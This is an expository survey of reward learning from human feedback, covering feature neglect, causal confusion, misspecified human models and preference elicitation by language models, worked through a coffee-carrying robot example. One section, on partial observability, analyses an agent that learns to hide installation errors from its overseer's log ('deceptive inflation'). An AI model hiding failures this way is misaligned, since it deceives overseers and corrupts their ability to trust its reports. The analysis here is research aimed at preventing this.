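The test can miss a neglected feature that happens to vary little. If the laptop stood in a far corner throughout the demonstrations, or if the overseer always carried the cup straight over it because that was the easiest path, the distance between cup and laptop would hardly vary, and the robot would probably conclude that she had controlled it carefully. High variance can mean either that she forgot the laptop or that she doesn't mind how close the cup gets, and the question is meant to find out which.

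The robot names the feature it is unsure about and requests new demonstrations that focus on it. It then relies on the new demonstrations mainly for that feature and on the old ones mainly for the rest. In simulations with 10 initial demonstrations and up to 5 new ones, this recovered more reward than asking about random features whenever one of the four features was underspecified. With two underspecified features, the size of the advantage depended on the pair. The simulated teachers suited the method well because they completely ignored the neglected features at first, then ignored everything except the feature the robot named.

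### Does it help to name the feature?

Merker and colleagues then tested the request with 12 people and a real robot arm carrying a mug. Each participant gave new demonstrations under three conditions: the robot asked for them without comment, asked after carrying out the motion it currently rated best, or asked while naming the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers combined the new demonstrations with a fixed initial set and learned a reward function from them. They then measured how much the true reward of the resulting behaviour had changed, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst trajectories in the test set.

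| | Plain request | After watching the robot | Robot names the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in true reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload, out of 100 | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Participants who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The difference in reward was statistically significant, but the differences in workload and preference were not. More teaching improved the reward only in the feature-naming condition, and by just about 2% of the scale.

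The gain also depended on how the robot learned from the demonstrations. When it treated the old and new ones alike, the demonstrations that followed a named feature changed the reward by $-0.017$, no better than the others. When the researchers applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. So most of the benefit seems to come from the robot knowing what the person was attending to, and much less from better demonstrations. Merker and colleagues argue, reasonably, that only the explanation justifies the weighting, because otherwise the robot has no reason to think the person attended to that feature. But a robot that suspected the right feature and said nothing might have done almost as well.

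The demonstrations also changed in a way that fits this reading. The average distance from the named object barely changed, but people became less careful about the features the robot hadn't named. The distance from the named object also varied more from person to person. The phrase "uncertain about the distance to the laptop" named a feature without specifying what to show about it, so some people demonstrated a safe working distance, while others moved the mug as far away as they could.

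The condition in which people watched the robot first is the most relevant to whether corrections find errors by themselves. People saw the faulty behaviour and knew all the goals, yet they often emphasised the wrong feature afterwards. Recognising that a motion is wrong is evidently a separate skill from knowing which feature caused it. Some people still liked this condition best because it gave them a definite path to correct.

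The study made the task easier than it would be at home. The researchers supplied the list of candidate features. They also told participants all four goals at the start and repeated them before each condition, so nobody had to remember unaided to keep coffee away from the laptop. The explanation always named the right feature, whatever the variance test would have found. The result therefore supports the last step of the method, from a correct diagnosis to a better reward, while the evidence for the diagnosis itself comes from simulation.

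### Comparisons aimed at the neglected feature

Asking for more demonstrations relies on someone who has already found the feature hard to demonstrate. *Asking Smarter Questions*, the October 2026 follow-up by Merker and colleagues, uses the same diagnosis to choose comparisons. The robot keeps what the demonstrations taught it about well-covered features, discards what they seemed to show about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then picks comparisons by information gain, as usual. Because nearly all its uncertainty is now about the neglected features, it asks about them without needing a special rule.

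In the coffee scene, suppose careless demonstrations have led the robot to assign a probability of only 0.1 to the closeness penalty being 10 rather than 2. Comparing the short and long routes would then gain it only 0.26 bits of information, against 0.71 if it first resets the probability to 0.5. The reset assumes that the demonstrations were careless. If she really didn't mind coffee near the laptop, the robot discards good evidence and has to ask her for it again.

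In two simulated scenes, one with coffee and one with a utensil near a hot stove, resetting the belief gave 13.0% more reward than ordinary information gain after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The advantage peaked at 30.8% after four questions. When the diagnosis wrongly included a feature that the demonstrations had covered well, the robot performed worse at first and needed several answers to catch up.

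The robot can also tell the overseer which feature to focus on as she compares. In simulation this helped at first, but when only one feature had been neglected, performance later declined because she answered as if nothing else mattered. Her answers showed that distance from the laptop is good, but not how to weigh it against time or height. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction to include other features as the neglected one becomes clearer, but have not yet tested this.

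Twelve people answered ten comparisons in each of two tasks under every combination of the two ideas. Resetting the belief and naming the feature each led to significantly better rewards, and doing both helped more than the sum of their separate effects. People found the questions easier and reported a lower workload when the robot named the feature, but they didn't significantly prefer these questions. One participant said they liked balancing the features themselves. The participants rated the physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 among the people who gave demonstrations in the earlier study.

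This is stronger evidence for targeted questions than the May study, though the researchers again gave the robot the correct list of neglected features and told the participants the four goals. It suggests that comparisons are the better way to determine a feature's weight once the uncertain feature has been identified.

### Features that vary together

The robot that avoids the cup instead of the laptop has both features on its list, and the overseer may have been paying full attention. The difficulty is that the two objects stand side by side, so a penalty of 10 for the laptop and none for the cup leads to the same answers as the reverse. A comparison in that scene therefore has zero information gain about which hypothesis is right. If the robot can propose a scene with the laptop alone, the same comparison of routes gains about 0.92 bits.

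A robot that remains uncertain may behave well in the meantime. If it considers both hypotheses equally likely, the average penalty for the laptop is 5, enough to make it take the long route in the first kitchen. Most neural-network reward models lack this protection because they commit to one explanation.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 52,326 comparisons in each of three simulated tasks: reaching a target with a two-jointed arm, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch. They used a known reward function to label the comparisons without error, and gave the networks every measurement on which that function depended. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

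| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | True reward, trained on learned reward | True reward, trained on true reward | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | −42.7 | −5.6 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 | 128.9 | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 | 248.4 | 1% | 97% |

The networks predicted new answers very well, but the policies trained on them did badly. Each learned reward gave its own bad policy a higher score than the good one, so the policy training didn't cause the failure.

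In the feeding task, nearly all the examples brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. The network should have learned to reward a smaller distance between the spoon and the mouth, but it learned to reward a lower value of the spoon's position minus the mouth's. The two are equivalent in front of the face, but the difference in position keeps falling as the spoon goes past the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, faster joints were weakly correlated with higher rewards in the training data. The policy could keep gaining this false reward by increasing the speed far beyond anything in the data, so the robot folded its arm and spun.

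Tien and colleagues call this *causal confusion*, meaning that the network relies on something that accompanies what the person wants instead of the thing itself. It is hard to detect before the policy exists. When a simulated user mislabelled about 3% of the pairs, test accuracy stayed high but the policy got much worse. On the training data, the reward learned from these noisy answers was even closer to the true reward by EPIC distance than one learned from perfect answers (0.136 against 0.165). On the states that the policies went on to visit, it was farther from the true reward.

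Missing features make confusion worse. When Tien and colleagues hid the measurements of where the food was, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward did the task 99% of the time without those measurements. The robot therefore needed them to learn from comparisons what the person wanted, but not to do the task. Without them, the network put more weight on the features it had, including joint angles that had nothing to do with the task.

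Tien and colleagues tried to correct the learned reward by adding comparisons that involved the latest policy's behaviour in each of 50 rounds. The policy stayed poor even though test error stayed very low. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and its result seems to conflict with the success of PBRR. One difference is that PBRR starts from a mostly sound written reward, while these networks learned only from comparisons.

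Changing the inputs helped more. Removing measurements that were irrelevant to the true reward greatly improved the reaching robot's performance, but not that of the feeding robot, whose error involved a measurement that did matter. In the scratching task, more data, larger networks and fewer irrelevant inputs all failed. Adding one feature that recorded whether the robot had just made a proper scratch drastically improved performance. The network's inputs already contained everything needed to compute this feature, but it hadn't learned to do so from the comparisons.

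Somebody still has to know which feature to add or remove. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) gets this knowledge by asking people to give a reason with each choice. Adding the reasons significantly reduced causal confusion compared with earlier methods. In the coffee scene, the answer "because of the laptop" would show which object mattered, which no number of comparisons could show if the cup was always beside the laptop.

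## Overseers who misjudge, or whose answers are misread

A robot with the right list of features can still learn the wrong reward if the overseer's answers don't reflect what she wants. She may press the wrong button or misjudge what she sees. The robot may also misread sensible answers because its model of how she chooses is wrong.

### Slips and systematic errors

Suppose the overseer compares the short and long routes in the first kitchen, where the long one takes 4 extra units of time, and her true closeness penalty is 5. Under the noisy-rational model with $\beta = 1$, she picks the long route 73% of the time. A learner can run this calculation backwards. If she picks the long route in a fraction $f$ of many comparisons, the penalty that fits best is

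$$\hat p = 4 + \ln\frac{f}{1-f}$$

which gives 5 when $f$ is 0.73. Her occasional choice of the short route does no harm, because the model expects it.

Suppose she watches the routes on video, and a low camera makes the arm look farther from the laptop than it is. A closeness of 1 looks like 0.6, so she judges the short route as if the penalty were 3 and picks the long one only 27% of the time. The table shows roughly where the estimate will fall in 95% of cases.

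| Number of answers | She only slips | The camera also misleads her |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 to 6.4 | 1.6 to 4.4 |
| 100 | 4.6 to 5.4 | 2.6 to 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 to 5.1 | 2.9 to 3.1 |

The long route is better whenever the penalty is above 4. After ten misled answers, the robot is still somewhat unsure which route to take, but after a thousand it is sure of the wrong one and incurs a regret of 1 on every trip. A robot that stops asking once it expects to learn little will also stop asking at this point.

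Random slips can also distort the estimate if the model leaves them out. If she presses the wrong button one time in ten, whatever the routes are, $f$ falls to 0.68 and the estimate to 4.8. But as long as she presses the wrong button less than half the time, slips can't change which route she picks more often.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same reasoning to people whose state at the time sways how they rate chatbot answers. If their state moves the probability that they prefer one answer to another from 0.50 to 0.53, the fitted difference in reward between the two answers shifts by about 0.12. Raters who work under the same conditions can share the bias, so hiring more of them may not remove it.

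### Can behaviour show what a person wants and where she errs?

The robot could correct for the camera if it knew about it, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it could not find out just by watching the overseer, however long it watched. They model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which covers everything that turns what she wants into what she does, including her biases. They then assume the learner knows her policy perfectly, so it can predict what she would do in every situation.

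Even then, every possible reward function fits, because some planner turns it into exactly that policy. Suppose the overseer always carries the coffee by the short route. All of these explanations predict that:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| A closeness penalty of 2 | She picks the best route |
| A closeness penalty of 10 | She overlooks the laptop |
| Nothing | She takes the short route regardless |
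| The opposite of the first row, so that delay and closeness please her | She picks the worst route |

Observing her in other kitchens can resolve some of the ambiguities described earlier, but not this one. Whatever the robot does, some reward function that fits her behaviour gives it at least half the largest possible regret.

A scientist would normally prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both the planner and the reward function, and argue that it doesn't help:

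1. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce her policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
2. Some absurd explanations are hardly longer than that. One is that she wants nothing and just follows this policy. Another is that she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she happens to do.
3. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length.
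4. The true explanation needs extra information about how strong each bias is and when it applies. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

If all four steps hold, a preference for simplicity favours the absurd explanations over the true one. The second and third steps assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation has the shortest program. The fourth step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that people disagree about which choices are rational and that centuries of work have produced no simple theory of the subject.

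The conjecture could be wrong, because the shortest program for her policy might be one that computes it from her goals and habits of thought, just as the shortest description of the planets' motion uses the law of gravity. The true explanation would then be about as short as the absurd ones. But the third step would still stand. A program that looks for the worst option is just as short as one that looks for the best, so the robot couldn't use simplicity alone to tell what she wants from its opposite.

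Asking her doesn't avoid the problem, since her answers are behaviour too. To learn from "I mind about the laptop", the robot must assume she tends to say what she means.

The usual reply is that a few modest assumptions like that one are enough, and Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope so. They point out that people often agree when they judge each other's motives, so people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. In the coffee scene, assuming that she gets what she wants more often than she would by chance rules out the last two rows of the table. To separate the first two, the robot could assume that she wants the same thing at noon and at dusk but sees better at noon. If she avoids the laptop at noon and carries coffee over it at dusk, the second row is the better explanation.

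In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) had already built a learner on explicit assumptions of this kind. It infers a person's preferences together with any false beliefs and any tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. When it observes only a few actions, several explanations often fit, but it can list the same range of explanations that people give.

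A robot can also intervene to create a contrast like the one between noon and dusk. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examines whether a user's bias is identifiable from behaviour, and proposes active interventions to distinguish between explanations that passive observation can't. Each intervention still relies on an assumption about what it changes. For example, comparing noon and dusk gives the wrong answer if the overseer is also more relaxed about her laptop in the evening.

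### How wrong can a model of the overseer be?

The robot needs a model of how people choose, and no such model is exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes the standard models tolerate when the learner has unlimited demonstrations. A model in which people never err tolerates none, but the noisy-rational model tolerates some. If only its value of $\beta$ is wrong, the learner still ranks all policies correctly. The learner also finds the best policies when the person departs from the model in other ways, as long as the actions she takes most often in each state are the best ones.

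The tolerance for a wrong $\beta$ depends on leaving the scale of the reward free. In the coffee scene, the scale is fixed because the time penalty is set to 1. Suppose the true closeness penalty is 10 and the overseer's true $\beta$ is 0.5, so she picks the long route 95% of the time. A learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ will estimate a penalty of 7. With that estimate it still picks the right route in the first kitchen, but in the second, where the long route takes 8 extra units of time, it picks the short route and incurs a regret of 2.

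None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong assumptions about how the environment responds to actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that even a tiny error of either kind can put the learned reward at half the maximum STARC distance from the true one. Suppose the overseer is indifferent to a doormat. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 can fit her behaviour with a reward of 910 for stepping onto the mat and $-1{,}000$ for stepping off it on the next move, because $910 - 0.91 \times 1{,}000 = 0$. If the robot then plans with a discount factor of 0.90, each visit to the mat is worth $910 - 900 = 10$, so it will keep stepping back onto the mat.

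A learner that favours small rewards would never choose such a function. Skalse and Abate say that limiting the set of possible reward functions may avoid the problem, provided the set still includes the true one.

They also prove that no model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward can guarantee a nearly correct reward if the observed policy is slightly off. This is partly because of how STARC measures distance. In the first kitchen, overseers with penalties of 3.99 and 4.01 behave almost identically, but one prefers the short route and the other the long one, so the STARC distance between their rewards is as large as it can be. Confusing the two rewards causes a regret of only 0.01.

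Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they also begin with a negative result. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. They do this by changing only the probabilities of the actions in the data. In their example, a person with one extreme reward is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose from an interval around the observed action, but the interval is so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly changes.

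Real biases are unlikely to match the data so precisely. Hong and colleagues therefore assume *log-concavity*, which requires people to respond smoothly to their rewards. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads them to prefer vanilla. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the weights is at most a constant times the error in the human model.

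In simulations, small errors in the learner's model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. The simulated people overvalued near rewards, underestimated how often their moves would go astray or were still learning the task. The researchers also had ten people play *Lunar Lander*, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land, and its estimate improved steadily as its model moved closer to their real play. However, the learner had to infer only one number, and the researchers used a single network that imitated all ten players in place of the players themselves.

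Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error by straight-line distance between weights, assume that only one reward fits the data best, and leave open how often log-concavity holds. These are fair criticisms of the theorem, but Skalse and Abate are addressing a different question, because they want a guarantee that covers every conceivable reward function. For a robot with four known features and varied evidence, Hong and colleagues' results seem the better guide. Their results are less reassuring for a large neural network that can represent something like the doormat reward.

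*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested whether modelling a person's bias is worthwhile by comparing learners given her type of irrationality with learners that assumed she was noisily rational. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself, which sometimes made inference easier. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because she hasn't considered a larger one farther off. A learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that the distant reward can't be much larger.

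A partial remedy is to vary $\beta$ between answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts it where a bias seems likely, and reports better reward learning even when biases are detected imperfectly. In the coffee scene, a learner could set $\beta$ close to zero for videos from the low camera, so that those answers hardly count. But somebody has to decide which answers are biased. The same paper raises the question of what it means to recover a person's "true" preference when she has expressed a different one. Recovering it seems to require the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

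### When the overseer sees only part of what happened

The low camera distorts the overseer's view no matter what the robot does. In other cases, the machine's own actions affect what she sees, and training on her answers can then reward it for looking successful. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse an AI agent that installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The overseer reads only the log.

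Installing the driver is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages, but hiding a failure this way subtracts another 1. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time. When the log shows only the driver, the overseer considers it equally likely that the agent hid a failure (a total of $-5$) or stopped after installing the driver (a total of 1). She therefore values this log at $-2$ and a log with a visible failure at $-4$.

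| Policy | True expected reward | Expected reward as she judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Ordinary training on the overseer's comparisons maximizes the last column, so the agent learns to hide errors. She is not especially gullible, since she suspects a hidden failure half the time, but hiding errors looks better to her than logging them unless she suspects one at least 5/6 of the time.

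Greater suspicion solves this problem but can cause another. Suppose the installation succeeds only one time in ten and the overseer's suspicion is 0.9. The agent should stop after installing the driver, for a reward of 1, but the overseer would value the resulting log at $-4.4$. She would correctly value an open attempt to install CUDA at $-2.5$, its true expected reward. Training therefore produces an agent that attempts the installation, though it will probably fail, because the log then shows that the agent hid nothing.

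Lang and colleagues call the first failure *deceptive inflation*. The policy makes the overseer overestimate its reward by more than she would overestimate the best policy's, so it looks better to her. In the second, *overjustification*, the policy gives up true reward to keep her from underestimating how much it earns. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best to her but isn't must show at least one of these failures.

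The learner can do better if it knows what the overseer believes when she reads each log. In four simulated cases, a learner that ignored her limited view never found the best policy, while one that took it into account found it in three. The fourth case shows that knowing her beliefs isn't always enough. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. If she considers the two possibilities equally likely, adding 100 to the reward for one and subtracting 100 from the reward for the other changes none of her answers. The learner could therefore model her beliefs perfectly and still learn a reward function that leads the agent to hide errors.

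### Modelling what the overseer believes

In the installation example, the learner has to know how probable the overseer considers every possible sequence of events. Nobody forms such detailed beliefs about a complex task. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that the learner model her beliefs about features instead. If $\epsilon_i(o)$ is how much of feature $i$ she believes is present when she sees $o$, she judges what she sees by

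$$G(o) = \sum_i w_i\,\epsilon_i(o)$$

The learner treats the overseer's answer as a response to the behaviour she thinks she saw. Lang and Forré describe an early experiment in which evaluators approved of a simulated robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball but was only in front of it. A learner that knew of this mistake could take their approval as evidence that they wanted the hand to grasp the ball.

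In the example with the low camera, the learner would need to know that a closeness of 1 looks like 0.6 to the overseer. She picked the long route 27% of the time, so the estimated penalty solves $0.6p - 4 = -1$, which gives the correct value of 5. If the learner thought the laptop looked even farther away to her, at a closeness of 0.5, it would estimate 6, which is wrong but still leads to the right route in the first kitchen. Lang and colleagues prove that if the overseer's feedback leaves no ambiguity about the reward, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

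This requires the learner to know which features she uses and how strongly she believes each one is present in everything she sees. Her true reward must also be a weighted sum of those features. And the model must be *complete*, meaning her feedback leaves no ambiguity, which holds if what she sees varies in every way that real behaviour can. If the camera never shows the laptop, she believes closeness is 0 in every video, and modelling her beliefs cannot recover the penalty.

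No one can list a person's features exactly, but Lang and Forré show that a substitute model is enough if it *covers* her model, which roughly means that its features translate linearly into hers in a way that matches her beliefs. They suggest building the substitute from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, because such a network may already represent the concepts people use. The proposal is theoretical, and nobody can check coverage directly without knowing her beliefs. The substitute would also have to capture her misconceptions, since a model that represented only what really happened would infer that the evaluators approved of a hand missing the ball.

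### Do people judge a clip by its total reward?

A learner can misread even an overseer who sees everything clearly, if she answers a different question from the one it assumes. Many methods show her two short segments of behaviour and assume that she compares their summed rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox et al., 2022) proposes that people instead compare regret, meaning how far each segment falls short of the best behaviour.

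Suppose one clip shows the robot moving towards the table for 2 units of time, and another shows it moving away for 2. There is no laptop nearby, so both clips have a summed reward of $-2$, and the usual model predicts that the overseer is equally likely to choose either. But the first clip has no regret, while the second has a regret of 4, because the robot has wasted 2 units and needs another 2 to get back. With $\beta = 1$, the regret model predicts that the overseer will choose the first clip 98% of the time. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses an example with the same numbers and predicts that readers will agree with the regret model.

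When Knox and colleagues compared the two models on preferences from real people, the regret model described the preferences better and led to better learned rewards. Two small later studies fit this result. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared segments with the summed reward displayed above each one. In some pairs, most still chose the segment with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated segments and often gave different ratings to segments with similar totals. Neither study shows that regret was the reason. People may also have reacted to how smoothly the robot moved, as they seemed to when deciding whether to correct a robot arm.

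If people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by total reward, the mismatch may do little harm when the learner is flexible and has plenty of data. It would learn a reward of 0 for each step towards the table and $-2$ for each step away, where the true reward is $-1$ for both. The difference is potential-based shaping, so the best policy stays the same. When outcomes depend on chance, the learned function also depends on the training environment's probabilities, and it may fail if those change. A learner whose only features are time and closeness lacks the feature it would need to explain her preference.

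Simulated overseers can't show how people judge. Yet *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* reports that a review of work from 2012 to 2024 found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms for learning from preferences had been tested on people other than their authors. Larger studies are feasible. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) describes one in which 101 people recruited online taught a robot, and measures the regret of what the robot learned.

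### Which overseer to ask

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, show that when several people can answer, the most reliable one is not always the best to ask. Someone who never errs reveals only which option is better, while the mistakes of someone who sometimes confuses options of similar value also give some information about how much better it is.

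Suppose the penalty is either 6 or 12, with equal probability, and the robot asks an overseer to choose between the short and long routes in the first kitchen. The long route is better in both cases, so a perfect overseer always picks it and the robot learns nothing about the penalty. An overseer with $\beta = 1$ picks the short route 12% of the time if the penalty is 6 and almost never if it is 12, so her answer gives the robot 0.06 bits of information. At $\beta = 0.5$ the answer gives 0.11 bits, but at $\beta = 0.1$ her choices are so erratic that it gives only 0.02. If the possible penalties are 2 and 10, however, the better route depends on the penalty, and a perfect overseer's answer is the most informative.

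Barnett and colleagues' algorithm draws a random pair of options and asks the person whose answer should bring the learner's belief closest to the true weights. This did better than always asking the most rational person. They prove that the belief converges to the true weights if everyone has the same reward function and follows the noisy-rational model with a known $\beta$. They warn against choosing people by volume removal, which may favour higher values of $\beta$ even when the resulting belief is no more accurate.

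Errors are informative here only because the model assumes they become rarer as the gap grows. Suppose instead that someone with a penalty of 10 presses the wrong button one time in ten, however large the gap. A learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ infers from her errors that the routes are close in value, and estimates a penalty of 6.2. It then takes the wrong route in the second kitchen.

The robot also has to find out how reliable each person is. One person might pick the long route 88% of the time and another 73%. If they share a reward function, the noisy-rational model implies that the first person's $\beta$ is twice the second's. But the second person may instead mind less about the laptop, and the two percentages alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Asking more people averages out their independent mistakes, but if they all watch through the same low camera, the estimate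 still settles at 3 when the true penalty is 5.

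## Preferences given in words to language models

An overseer who can talk to her robot can state her preferences without pushing its arm or comparing videos. If she tells a robot that has measured only time to keep the coffee away from her laptop, it learns that laptops matter too. No formal rule for choosing queries could have led it to ask about them.

But her sentence names the feature without giving its weight. Suppose her true closeness penalty is 10 and avoiding the laptop takes 15 extra units of time. A robot that treats her words as a ban makes the detour, with a regret of 5. A robot that treats them as a mild preference, worth 3 units of time, carries the coffee over the laptop even in the first kitchen, with a regret of 6. She also hasn't said whether her request applies to an empty cup or a closed laptop. A language model has to infer both the weight and the scope of her request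 from what people usually mean. It has to do the same for a standing rule or a *rubric*, a list of written criteria for grading behaviour.

### Letting the model ask

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had a language model conduct the interview. They call the approach generative active task elicitation (GATE), and its aim is to minimize

$$\alpha\,C(s) + \beta\,A(f,\hat f(s))$$

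where $s$ is the transcript of the conversation, $C$ is the effort it took, and $A$ is how far the model's predictions $\hat f$ differ from the person's own judgements $f$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each part counts.

The model, GPT-4, asked open questions or yes-or-no questions, or invented edge cases for the person to judge. In a task about which email addresses a website should accept, for example, it could ask for the person's views on special characters, ask whether to allow subdomains, or make up an odd address and ask whether to accept it. The other tasks were to predict which articles the person would want to read and when they would think it ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

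The study had 388 participants, who spent five minutes either in one of these conversations or on an older method, such as writing a paragraph about their preferences. Each participant then judged new cases, and the model predicted the answers. The model's score was the probability it had given to the participant's actual answer. This measure rewards overconfident predictions. If a participant would say yes 70% of the time, a model that gives yes a probability of 0.7 scores 0.58 on average, while one that gives it a probability of 1 scores 0.7.

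The conversations improved predictions in all three tasks, although in the email task only those using edge cases improved them significantly. They did better than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, and people found them no more demanding. In the email task, the paragraphs made predictions slightly worse than having no information. One participant wrote that addresses should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. People can write a faulty proxy in plain English as easily as in numbers, and an edge case can expose the fault because the person has to judge an example instead of stating a rule.

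### Training a model to ask better questions

GPT-4 had only a prompt to guide its questions, but in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model to ask them. They took written profiles of people's taste in films and removed one item at a time, starting with the most specific. For each removed item, a language model wrote a question that would recover it. The smaller model trained on these steps in reverse, so it learned to ask about genres first and then about details such as directors and humour. It then questioned a simulated user for up to ten turns. The rebuilt profile's wording overlapped with the original's by 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.4 before training.

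Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, also counted the user's effort in answering questions. They gave the agent vague versions of precise programming and research requests, and showed a simulated user the precise versions. The agent earned reward for completing the task, and a bonus of 0.05 if the precise request contained the answers to all its questions. It lost 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that would have required her to do research.

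In one task, the agent had to find the functions in a program that needed changing. When it could not converse with the user, vague requests reduced its score from 64.5 to 44.1 out of 100. After training, it asked questions about every vague request and few of the precise ones. Sun and colleagues also tested it with 33 people who had programming experience. They gave it an average rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5, which solved more of the problems. In 79% of sessions, they thought the number of questions was about right. The trained agent had asked simulated users almost no high-effort questions, but it asked real people more of them than the other models did.

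Simulated users can distort training as well as testing. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards an agent's question according to how much the simulated user's answer helps. When a weaker model played the user, the trained agent recognised only 46% of ambiguous requests, down from 87%. The weaker model's answer matched the user's intent in just one of eight cases checked. Better simulators are instead too helpful. In the customer-service tasks of *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, who volunteered all the relevant information and never lost patience.

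### Ask, relax or act

An agent also has to know when a question is unnecessary. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, give an exact criterion. Let $\Gamma(p)$ be the set of acceptable actions if the user's preferences are $p$. The agent looks at

$$\bigcap_{p}\Gamma(p)$$

the actions that are acceptable under every $p$ consistent with what she has said. If there are any, it should take one. If every $p$ allows some action but no action suits them all, it should ask. If her constraints rule out every action, it should propose the cheapest permitted change to them.

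In the coffee scene, suppose the closeness penalty is either 6 or 12. In the first kitchen, the long route is best under either penalty, so the robot should take it. In the second, the best route depends on the penalty, so the robot should ask her which one applies. If she wants the coffee within 12 units of time and never carried over the laptop, no route in either kitchen meets both requirements. Knowing her penalty wouldn't help, so the robot should ask her to relax one requirement.

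Li, Lin and colleagues wrote 4,320 tasks about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching pairs. The tasks came in pairs that differed only in whether the model had to ask a question or relax a constraint. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of tasks, but got both tasks right in only 85.6% of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should simply have acted, which is a failure rate of about 14% on those tasks, compared with under 1% on the rest. Anthropic's Claude-5-Sonnet made 468 of its 551 errors on tasks where it should simply have acted.

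A robot handling hot coffee is better off asking too many questions than too few. But needless questions still use up the overseer's patience, and she may start to answer without thinking.

The errors also depended on how the prompt described the required answer. On a subset of the tasks, GPT-6-Astra's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.6% when the prompt specified what each kind of response must contain, and to 97.6% when it also included a request for evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. The improvement isn't surprising, because writing out that evidence is most of the calculation the criterion requires.

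Like minimax regret, the criterion ignores probabilities, so it can require questions about very unlikely possibilities. The preference tasks also left only two possibilities open, and the model could work out both from the prompt, but a real request doesn't come with a list of everything the user might want.

### Turning a conversation into rules

GATE uses the whole transcript for every decision. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, condense the conversation into a short list of rules that people can read and other models can use. Their system, CLIPR, starts with example requests, such as one for a drink to go with a sandwich, and several acceptable actions for each. A language model identifies attributes, such as temperature, that differ among these actions and that the conversation hasn't settled, and generates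 questions about them. When it judges that it has enough information or reaches its question limit, it writes rules such as "Always serve drinks cold."

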